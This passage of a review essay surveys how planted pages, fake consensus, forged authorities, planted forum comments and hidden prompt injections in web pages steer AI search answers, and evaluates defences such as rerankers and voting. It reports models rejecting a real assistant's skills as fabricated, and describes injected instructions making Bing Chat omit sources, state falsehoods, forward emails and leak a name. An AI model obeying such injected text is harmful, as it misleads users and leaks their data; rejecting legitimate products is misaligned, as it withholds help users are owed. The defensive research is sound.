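Suppose one in ten weedkillers is good, and a reviewer is three times as likely to recommend a good one as a bad one. Three independent recommendations raise the odds that a weedkiller is good from 1/9 to 27/9, a probability of 75%. If two of the reviewers copied the third, there is only one judgment, and the probability is 25%. If the seller wrote all three reviews, they would exist whether or not the product was good, so the probability stays at 10%. Agreement between independent reviewers is good evidence, and synthetic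 consensus exploits this by making reviews look independent when they aren't.

The result for repeated pages seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition swayed models. Their models had to choose between two tables without reasoning first, while Gemini 3 Flash read ten search results and could search again. Neither experiment fully separates the number of sources from the amount of new text. Each additional source in SearchGEO had its own wording and arguments, so Gemini may have responded to the extra arguments as well as the apparent number of authors.

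Chen and colleagues also suggest that plain consensus can work better than the citation chain because an explicit authority prompts a model to check it. The evidence is thin, since consensus did better only with Gemini 3 Flash, by three questions out of 44, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, by one.

#### A defensive prompt

Chen and colleagues then gave three of the more vulnerable models a defensive prompt with instructions to rank sources by type, treat web pages as possibly hostile and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The overall success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. The prompt was clearly worth adding, but its rule about independent sources helps only if the model can identify which sources are independent, because three planted pages appear to satisfy it.

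The software around a model can also change the result. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly its default settings lowered the attack success rates against DeepSeek and MiniMax. But it raised the success rate of forged authority against Gemini by 31.8 percentage points, to about 59%. The researchers didn't find out which part of OpenClaw was responsible.

#### A robust model that rejected legitimate products

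Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, often by pointing out that some results looked coordinated and answering from the others. GPT-5.4 mini was nearly as robust but seemed to rely more on what it had learned in training, averaging 1.4 searches per question. Since all the promoted brands were invented, a model that discounts unfamiliar names will do well on this test, but the same tendency could hurt a real company with a new product.

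A smaller experiment found this problem in Claude. The researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.4 mini which "skill", or add-on, to install in OpenClaw for ten sensitive tasks. When the search results were all real, Claude gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe, although both exist. GPT-5.4 mini gave a useful answer every time. When the researchers added three fabricated pages that agreed on an invented skill, Claude rejected the skill in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended it and supplied the installation command in all ten.

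In this experiment, an attack success rate of 0% came with a false rejection rate of 80%. The false rejections may be a narrow problem, since Claude rejected nothing legitimate in three questions about Hermes, another agent system, or in eight about ordinary developer tools. It also stopped rejecting OpenClaw when four of the tasks involved only reading information, although it still gave a useful answer to only one of them.

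#### The assumption that the page is retrieved

These rates apply only when the attacker's pages reach the search results, because the first search in the test always returned them. If planted pages appeared in only one search in 20, the average success rate would fall from 13.4% to about 0.7%. The test also used developer versions of the models with the researchers' own search software, so it didn't include any filtering that the companies add to their products. It is a good guide to which false evidence persuades a model, but it doesn't measure how often users see the resulting wrong answers.

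### The invented hot-dog contest

Getting a page retrieved can be easy if nobody else has written about the subject. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for it during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of the imaginary officers.

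Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the subject easy to dominate. The test is therefore weak evidence about questions on which thousands of pages already compete. But many practical questions are also narrow, such as which lawyer to hire for an unusual problem. Germain says he found companies using the same approach for medical products and financial advice.

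A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, tried and failed to take the title with an article about a later contest. Germain thinks his article ranked better because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, reporting on a hoax can help it spread. This would fit the finding that distinct sources matter, although one failed attempt is weak evidence.

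### State propaganda

Governments have more resources than a reporter with a personal website, but their stories often compete with good reporting. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In July, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, and also assessed the AI summaries on three of the search engines.

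The chatbots corrected the false stories about three quarters of the time on average. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out the false premise. AI summaries corrected the stories less often, though still more than half the time. Google's summaries did so for most questions and Bing's for fewer than half.

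NPR compared these tools with ordinary search by counting only cases where the false story went unchallenged. An AI answer failed if it never questioned the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant result on the first page repeated it. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The rule favored search engines, because one good link was enough to pass even if a user would probably have clicked a bad one, so the chatbots' advantage is probably real. The test doesn't explain that advantage, but chatbots may search more widely. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about cases in which a chatbot found the only article debunking a story, written in Turkish.

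The results for individual products are less certain. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its poor result depends on at most 14 answers. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, so corrections may have been easier to find than for a new rumour.

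One failure resembles the forged authorities in SearchGEO. Pro-Russian websites circulated a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

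Web search had looked more like a weakness a year earlier. The Decoder reported that in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, adding search led chatbots to cite propaganda sites, some with names resembling those of old newspapers. Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025 but then cited its posts on a Russian social media platform. The better results in 2026 may reflect progress, but the tests aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard's 2025 audit covered ten tools, used three kinds of prompts and included subjects such as health and company brands, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

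### A commercial network in China

Most of the pages discussed so far came from researchers, reporters or governments. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a commercial network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then traced the other clients these accounts promoted and found 3,755 accounts that appeared to work together. They analyzed 1,985 of these and estimated that the accounts had published 466,357 promotional articles.

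In a check of 72 accounts on Bilibili, one of the platforms, 92% of the accounts that the method assigned to the network did belong to it. The article count is less certain, because only 11% of the articles named an identified client in the title and software classified the rest. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153.

The articles were almost certainly written for machines to read. The median account on Bilibili had nine followers, although many accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts. About 96% of the articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, including health products and financial services. Ranked lists and other buying recommendations grew from 16% of promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

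The network's behavior also looked like synthetic consensus. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account promoted the client, another account did too, compared with 29.4% expected by chance. Some pairs of accounts copied each other's titles across platforms, typically within about half an hour. Even an accurate recommendation misleads if one vendor publishes it under dozens of names.

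#### How much reaches the answers

Tang and colleagues asked nine Chinese and American assistants for recommendations in product categories that the network promotes. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 7.2% if copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the client is also counted. The 20% figure is an upper bound on what they could trace, since it includes genuine news coverage.

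Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, accounts for most of the 4.5%. Network accounts wrote 18% of the pages it cited, compared with about 1% for the other eight assistants combined. Wenxin often cites Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, where the network is active. The paper reports that all nine assistants cite the network's articles, but the only matches for ChatGPT were pages that named a client, and those pages may have been honest coverage.

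In a separate set of 334 answers about 14 clients, eight assistants named the client 52% of the time and the category's leading brand 68% of the time. These figures don't show that the articles worked. A popular brand might well appear in half the answers without paying anyone, and clients with more articles weren't named more often. A fairer test would compare the clients with similar brands that hadn't bought any promotion. Better still, a vendor could choose at random which clients' articles to delay, and researchers could compare answers about the two groups before the delayed articles appear.

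Individual claims are easier to trace. The network had published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand, and many of them ranked it as the "king" above four "queens". Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it while citing one of the network's articles. Google's AI Overview instead named an established competitor as king and described the client's title as commercial promotion. The network also defended a stock-advice company with a public record of wrongdoing, but assistants mentioned in 19 of 25 answers about the company that a regulator had penalized it.

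In March 2026, Chinese national television exposed a GEO service that had made major assistants recommend a fictitious product. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month didn't fall afterwards, but the articles changed in style. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of promotional articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that asked a buyer's question became more common. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until September, when it switched to other formats within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then gave their own account of where the brand stood.

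## Defences against misleading pages

A search company can keep a misleading page out of its index, rank it below better pages, or limit how much one page can change the answer. Each defence can also harm honest pages, because good writing and manipulation often look alike.

### Google's spam rules

On 15 May 2026, Google changed its definition of spam to cover AI answers. The old wording covered only attempts to rank content highly, according to Search Engine Land. The policy now also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing rules. The new wording still matters because a page can rank highly by legitimate means and also contain text meant to steer the model.

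Google says it finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from its results. Its policies already banned hidden text and groups of sites that disguise mass-produced pages. Google enforced the policies with a spam update in June, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that Google hasn't said how it will detect manipulation of AI answers.

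Penalties against whole sites work better against a company that misuses its own website than against the Chinese promotional network, which posts from thousands of accounts on large platforms. As Tang and colleagues note, search spammers typically have to run or hack websites and build links to them. The network doesn't need to do either, so it leaves fewer of the traces that spam filters look for. Google also can't remove a whole platform without losing everyone else's posts. The platforms could delete the accounts once someone has traced them.

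### Planted comments

A manipulator may not even need an account that looks like a publisher. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech (2026) tested how much a single comment can influence these systems. They put 176 questions to three open deep research systems, on topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The systems also retrieved the same pages for different questions, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product comparisons.

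An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that the systems already use, instead of trying to get a new page to rank. The researchers simulated this by intercepting the search results and adding about 13 words to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page, promoting something fictitious. In one example, a system then "highly recommended" Sol Azteca, a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin.

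| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Those runs whose report named the invention | All runs whose report named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract describes 38–51% as a share of all reports, but the range covers only runs that retrieved the altered page. The rates would probably be lower in everyday use of a newer engine, since all three systems ran on GPT-4o mini and the researchers chose topics where people rely on community advice. After an early draft of the paper appeared, however, moderators of forums on medical supplements said that people were already trying such attacks, and changed how they moderate.

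Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they examined stops the attack without making the reports worse, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Blocking eight user-written platforms removes the planted comments, and it lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that their scores don't capture the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible but means that nobody has measured the loss. They also considered having a language model screen each page. Screening only user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, which seems acceptable, but they report no test of whether it would catch the planted text.

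The last defence tries to detect manipulation by comparing a finished report with one written from unaltered pages. The manipulated reports resembled their clean versions more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. But reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones, so two clean reports on the same question would make a fairer baseline. The defence is probably still ineffective, because one added recommendation changes little of a long report, and a live engine has no clean version to compare.

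Companies already differ in how much they rely on user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini's deep research system but only 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI's, although OpenAI's system may read such pages without citing them.

### Self-ranking lists

Many software companies publish articles on the best products in their field and put themselves first. Google seems to have become better at discounting these lists. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray examined Google's AI Overviews for 100 queries, such as "best help desk software", on three dates from April to June. The overviews cited companies' own lists 323 times, but in 224 of these cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that wrote the list. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026)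 reports that by October this share had risen to 83% and citations of such lists had fallen by 38%. *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports a similar trend across AI search, with a 30% drop in one month, based on over 2 million citations.

Ray and Seer both sell advice on search, but their figures are consistent. The cause of the decline is less clear. Ray thinks Google changed how it treats the lists. She also notes that Shopify, which had published more than 100 of them, seems to be deleting many, and an overview can't cite a deleted page. The 69% figure also lacks a baseline. A little-known company might be missing from most recommendations because few other pages recommend it.

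The overviews still seemed to use the rest of each list. Pylon, a help desk company, ranked itself first, ahead of Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout. The overview cited Pylon's page and recommended the other three. If Google did this deliberately, it was sensible, because a company's praise for its rivals is better evidence than its praise for itself. But the three rivals are well known, and the overview might have recommended them without Pylon's page.

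### Ranking originals above rewrites

Some optimized pages break no obvious rule. A rewrite can keep every fact on a page and change only the presentation, so a fact check finds nothing wrong. Filters for odd text don't help much either. They usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words surprising:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

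Filtering out text with high perplexity catches attacks that use strings of near-gibberish, but text written by a language model has low perplexity. Zhang and colleagues compared snippets containing planted text with ordinary ones and found that the planted snippet had the lower perplexity in about 68% of pairs. A filter that removed the oddest text would therefore remove honest posts first. Removing the most predictable text instead would penalize anyone who writes fluently.

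*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes GEO Defender, a system that learns how rewriting a page affects its rank. It starts with a small reranker, a model that scores retrieved pages and selects which ones reach the language model. Each training example has an original page, an optimized rewrite of it and another good page on the same question. The reranker learns to rank the original and the other good page above the rewrite.

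The training measures how far the new reranker moves each page from its old position. If $\pi_0(d)$ is the share of the total score that the old reranker gave page $d$, and $\pi_\theta(d)$ is the new share, the change is

$$r(d) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(d)}{\pi_0(d)}.$$

Suppose a rewritten page about lawn weeds drops from a share of 0.40 to 0.10, while the original and the other honest page each rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The log change in share is $\log(0.10/0.40)$, about $-1.39$, for the rewrite and about $+0.41$ for each honest page. Training rewards a wide gap between these numbers. It also penalizes the squared difference between the two honest pages' changes, which is zero here, so that the reranker can't succeed by raising one honest page's share while lowering the other's.

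Some rewrites will still get through, so GEO Defender also gives the language model written guidance. To write this guidance, another model compares answers that didn't rely on rewritten pages with answers that did or that ignored good pages. It turns the differences into short rules that describe warning signs and when those signs are harmless. The rules go into the prompt, so the method works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

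Li and colleagues tested GEO Defender on 616 sets of ten pages. One page in each set had been rewritten. The base reranker normally passed five pages to the model, and an attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. Averaged over five current models, GEO Defender cut the success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%. A perplexity filter left it at 50.03%. With GEO Defender, answers used 94.12% as much good evidence as answers based on ten unaltered pages, compared with 87.80% with no defence.

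| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Good evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written guidance only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Reranker and guidance | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The reranker provides most of the protection against misleading pages and barely affects good ones. Adding the guidance halves how often misleading pages still succeed, but it also lowers the model's use of good evidence by about 12 points. For GPT-5.5, the reranker alone looks like the better choice, especially since the rewritten pages contain the same facts as the originals.

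This also makes the fall from 50.32% to 6.20% harder to interpret. The original page was one of ten candidates for five places, so the model would presumably have used it some of the time before anyone rewrote it. A fair defence would return the page to that rate. If that rate was well above 6%, GEO Defender penalizes a publisher for optimizing a page instead of only cancelling the advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than method, and a reranker can't detect intent.

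GEO Defender trained on rewrites from three methods and still gave substantial protection against four others. But all seven methods predate the defence, and a publisher who could test new wording against the defended engine might do better.

#### Filters for similar pages

Other filters look for groups of pages that resemble one another. *TrustRAG* (2025) converts the retrieved texts to vectors, sorts them into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously dense one. It then checks the remaining texts against the model's own knowledge. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also removes texts that cluster too tightly. Both methods assume that an attacker's texts share phrasing or a template.

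The assumption that misleading pages form dense clusters holds when a vendor posts the same article under many names, but fails for a single planted comment, which has nothing to cluster with. It probably also fails for synthetic consensus when each page has its own wording and arguments. Honest pages can form dense clusters too, for example when several newspapers print the same agency report. Counting such a cluster as one source would be safer than deleting it.

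### Voting across separate pages

A more general approach is to assume that some bad pages will get through and limit their effect. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each page separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the page doesn't help, and the system then combines the answers. A planted page can change the answer drawn from it but can't influence how the model reads the other pages.

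For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose ten pages bear on whether vinegar kills grass. Seven lead to the answer "yes", one to "no", and two don't say. An attacker who replaces "yes" pages with "no" pages gets these results:

| Pages replaced | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each replacement takes a vote from the winner and can give one to its rival. If the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$, the winner survives any $r$ replacements when

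$$(a - r) - (b + r) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad a - b > 2r.$$

Here the margin is 6, which is more than twice 2 and equal to twice 3. So replacing two pages can't change the answer, but replacing three can force a tie.

In their main analysis, Xiang and colleagues consider an attacker who adds pages, pushing the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. The vote margin among the honest pages that remain must exceed the number of pages added. This rule is never stricter than the one for replacements, because the attacker can't choose which pages drop out.

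#### The guarantee

Most answers are not multiple choice, so the system must recognize that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" agree. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answer produced from each page, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages. With the default settings for short answers, if all ten pages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers. One planted page that repeats "Fuji" fifty times adds only one to the count, so the system drops it. If only five pages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one and the system keeps "Fuji".

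A second version adds up the probabilities the model predicts for each possible next word across the pages. Each page can add at most 1 to a word's total, which again limits the page's influence.

The guarantee applies to one question at a time. Let $a$ be the reference answer and $M$ a score for how well a response matches it. The system is $\tau$-robust on that question if

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau$$

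for every response $r'$ it could give after an attacker inserts $k'$ pages, with any content and in any position. The attacker may know everything about the system. When answers are simply right or wrong, $\tau = 1$ means that no such attack can make the answer wrong, and $\tau = 0$ means there is no guarantee.

With ten pages, one of them malicious, the keyword version running on Mistral 7B had this guarantee on 38 of 100 short-answer questions about recent news. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Under two known attacks, it answered 72% correctly, compared with 5% and 16% for ordinary RAG. Its accuracy against the strongest possible attack is therefore between 38% and about 72%. One of the two attacks used hidden instructions, which separating instructions from data addresses more directly.

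The calculation requires the reference answer and the unaltered pages, so it describes performance on a test set. A live engine has neither and can't certify that an answer is correct, but it could apply the voting rule to the votes it gets. If they are 7 to 1 for "yes", that answer would have won even if two of the ten pages were planted.

#### Independent honest pages

The guarantee holds only up to a certain number of bad pages, however many people wrote them. In the example, one company with three planted pages does as much damage as three attackers with one page each. Chen and colleagues used three pages for synthetic consensus in SearchGEO, which is enough to tie a 7–1 vote. On narrow questions, fewer honest pages contain useful information. If four pages agree and six don't answer, the result survives the replacement of only one page. For the invented hot-dog contest, there were no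 honest pages to outvote the hoax. Xiang and colleagues say the problem is solvable only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones, and their guarantee drops to zero when five of ten pages are bad.

The honest pages also need to be independent of one another. If six of the seven "yes" pages copied the seventh, an error in the original would be counted seven times and win the vote. Old pages can also outvote a new one, as when nine pages name last year's office-holder and one reports yesterday's resignation. Giving recent pages more weight would help, but the researchers deliberately ignore dates because an attacker can fake them.

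Recommendations are probably the hardest case for voting, because honest reviewers often disagree. If seven honest pages each recommend a different weedkiller, two planted pages that both recommend an eighth win by two votes to one. Voting therefore works much better for questions with one agreed answer than for the product questions that attract commercial manipulation. An engine could decline to answer when the margin is small, but then it would rarely recommend anything.

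#### Questions that combine pages

Separating the pages also loses information. Suppose someone asks whether a certain weedkiller is safe around cats. One page lists its ingredients, and another says that one of those ingredients is toxic to cats. Neither page alone answers the question, so every vote may be "I don't know", although an ordinary engine could combine the two.

RobustRAG can put several pages in each group, which helps if the two pages needed for an answer are in the same group. But ten pages in groups of three make only four groups, and one planted page can corrupt a whole group. In a test of the second version, groups of three removed a 7-point loss in accuracy but weakened the guarantee. For future work, Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones and voting on each.

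RobustRAG reduces quality more in long answers than in short ones. On biographies written by Mistral 7B, the average quality score fell from 78.4 with ordinary RAG to between 63.4 and 71.2 with RobustRAG. The models in these tests are old, and newer ones might combine the separate answers better. RobustRAG also took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The final step of the keyword version works without the pages, so an answer engine would have to add citations afterwards.

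### Rewards for honest optimization

Penalties alone give publishers no reason to improve their pages. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) treats the problem as a repeated game. A publisher sees the engine's current defence and rewrites its pages to gain citations. The engine then compares the old and new versions and adjusts its defence. In a five-round simulation with shopping questions, the publisher used AutoGEO to rewrite its pages, and the engine used a warning in its prompt as its defence. The pages gradually accumulated unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers became worse than they would have been without the contest.

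Their model also explains why an engine might give up on penalties. Within a simplified version of the game, the best strength for the penalty is

$$\alpha^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{B - C\rho}{Q + \gamma}\right\}$$

where $B$ is the benefit of suppressing manipulation and $\rho$ is the correlation between a page's quality and its signs of manipulation. $C$ is the cost of suppressing good content along with the bad. The denominator reflects diminishing returns and the cost of intervening. If $B$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 1, the engine should apply some penalty when $\rho$ is 0.2 but none once $\rho$ reaches 0.5. In other words, when the best pages also look the most optimized, penalizing optimization does more harm than good.

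Their proposed system, VCR, therefore gives credit for useful changes. Each page gets a suspicion score:

$$\text{suspicion} = \text{match} \times \text{size of edit} - \lambda \min(c_{\max},\ c_n n)$$

"Match" measures how closely the page fits known patterns of manipulation. $n$ is the number of facts that the original page supports and the rewrite makes easier to find. Each fact adds $c_n$ to the reward, up to a maximum, and $\lambda$ sets the reward's strength. In one example, a rewritten page about earbuds gets credit for highlighting an eight-hour battery, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud, but not for adding "expert-recommended". If the match is 0.8, the edit size is 0.5, $c_n$ is 0.1 and $\lambda = 1$, the three facts lower the suspicion score from 0.4 to 0.1. The engine then lists pages with lower scores earlier in the context and warns the model about the patterns,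 but doesn't remove any page.

On three sets of questions, VCR beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a score that combines resistance to manipulation with usefulness. This is promising, but the publishers in the test were simulated and ran the rewriting software they were given. Real publishers would look for weaknesses in the reward.

VCR checks the new version of a page only against the old one. If the original page falsely claimed an eight-hour battery, repeating the claim more prominently would still earn credit. A new page has no earlier version, so the formula neither penalises nor rewards it. Germain's hot-dog article would have had a suspicion score of zero. VCR is better suited to improving established pages than to stopping planted ones, and an engine would need to check the facts separately.

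### The cost of rejecting good sources

Every set of pages in the GEO Defender test contained a rewritten page, which makes a cautious defence look better than it would in ordinary use. If only 5% of searches returned a rewritten page, adding the written guidance to the reranker would stop that page from influencing about one in 400 of GPT-5.5's answers. If the model is just as cautious when all the pages are honest, it would also use less of the good evidence in the other 95% of searches.

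The right balance depends on the engine and the subject. Wenxin cited the Chinese network far more often than other assistants did, so it has more reason to tolerate some false rejections. An engine could also apply its strictest checks to product recommendations and lighter ones to questions where nobody profits from a wrong answer.

Many of the products that these defences wrongly reject are likely to come from new companies. The brands that AI Overviews recommended in Ray's examples were mostly established ones with many links and mentions elsewhere. Tests of these defences should therefore include real new products alongside invented ones, and count how often the engine rejects the real ones.

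## Instructions hidden in web pages

Most planted pages try to persuade a model with false evidence, but some use indirect prompt injection, which means they contain text addressed to the model as an instruction. For example, a retrieved page might include an instruction to recommend one brand of weedkiller and leave out its rivals. In SearchGEO, hidden instructions worked in only 0.3% of cases, far less often than false evidence did. They need separate treatment because they don't have to be believable and can call for actions unrelated to the user's question.

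### Commands and data in one stream

The company's instructions and the web page extracts reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The model has learned to follow instructions, and an instruction on a web page looks much like one from the company. Labels can show where a page begins and ends, but they are tokens too, so the model has to learn to respect them.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Until then, people had mostly worried about users typing malicious prompts. The paper pointed out that retrieval makes it harder to tell data and instructions apart, and compared processing an untrusted page to running a stranger's code. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the same problem as a mismatch of authority, since the page's author has no right to direct the system but influences it anyway.

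An attacker doesn't have to contact the user. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that one document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it, and that a filter on the user's messages won't detect it.

A good page about weeds consists largely of commands, such as "pull dandelions after rain." The model should pass these on to the user as advice without treating them as orders to itself, so telling it to disregard every command on a page wouldn't work.

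### Harm to the answer and harm through actions

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They hid instructions in the code of web pages on their own computer and opened the pages in Microsoft's browser, where Bing Chat, running in a sidebar, could read them.

One hidden instruction told Bing Chat not to use the *New York Times*. When asked for US headlines, Bing Chat still listed the newspaper among its links but left it out of the summary. When asked about the newspaper, it said the *Times* had lost its credibility, and in one session it cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge. Other instructions made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize or insert undisclosed advertising. Checking citations might catch the claim about Einstein but would probably miss the omission of the *Times*, because every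 sentence left in the summary could have a good source.

Hidden instructions can do harm beyond the answer when the system can take actions. In a mock email application, an instruction in one message made the model forward that message to the user's contacts, where it could affect other people's assistants. Even a system that only searches can leak information, because a search query or link can carry private details to a website the attacker controls. In one test, Bing Chat got a researcher posing as a journalist to reveal a real name, then offered a link with the name encoded in it.

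These were demonstrations, and Greshake and colleagues didn't measure success rates, though they say many of their instructions worked on the first attempt. They kept the pages off the public web to avoid harming anyone, so they didn't test whether a search would find them.

### Instructions found on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that people had already published. They searched for 3,963 typical phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet servers, added 3,312 more, for a total of 15,387.

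The true number is higher, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording, most other languages, text inside images, and pages that show an instruction only to AI visitors. The instances the search did find are repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them.

About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as code comments or the headers a server sends with the page. Site owners concealed others with tricks such as tiny fonts or text that matched the background colour, which brings the hidden share to about 87%. About half of all instances were in headers, which would never reach the model in an answer engine that passes it only a page's text.

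| Purpose | Instances | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by demanding useless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

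An instance can have more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than 15,387. Site owners wrote many of these instructions in response to automated scraping. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the instances, and 1.8% came from comments and other user posts.

Promotion is the most relevant purpose for search answers, and it accounts for about one instance in ten. That share may overstate how widespread the practice is, because the 542 promotional instances that told the model to cite a particular source came from only two sites. Instructions were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so ordinary searches probably return them less often than their share of the archive suggests.

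Google's security researchers reported a similar scan in April 2026. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, and promotional instructions, including one that automated marketing software seemed to have written. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Most of the attempts were unsophisticated, but malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could represent very few pages.

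### How often models comply, and the effect of page structure

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the instructions. They took 100 of those they had found, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| Format | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to produce a usable summary |
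|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all 13 models, compliance with hidden instructions averaged 3.9% in plain text, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% in formats that keep the page's structure. The highest rate was 8.0%, for small models reading plain text. Comparing that rate with the all-model figures for structured formats would exaggerate the benefit of structure.

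Many of the failures happened because the code was too long for the model. Excluding failed trials would raise compliance with HTML only to about 1.4%, but small models, which were the most likely to obey, also had the most trouble with long inputs. The snapshots rarely caused failures, so they are better evidence that structure helps.

The researchers attribute the difference to the structure, which shows the model where an instruction was hidden, whereas plain text makes it look like part of the article. Another possibility is that some formats didn't contain the instruction at all. Converting a page to plain text normally discards headers and code comments, so in some plain-text trials the model may have had no instruction to follow. A snapshot may also leave out text that a browser wouldn't show. If so, the snapshot protects the model by removing the instruction, and an answer engine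 could do the same by deleting invisible text before the model reads the page.

Recognizing an attack didn't always prevent it. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

### A competition to attack AI agents

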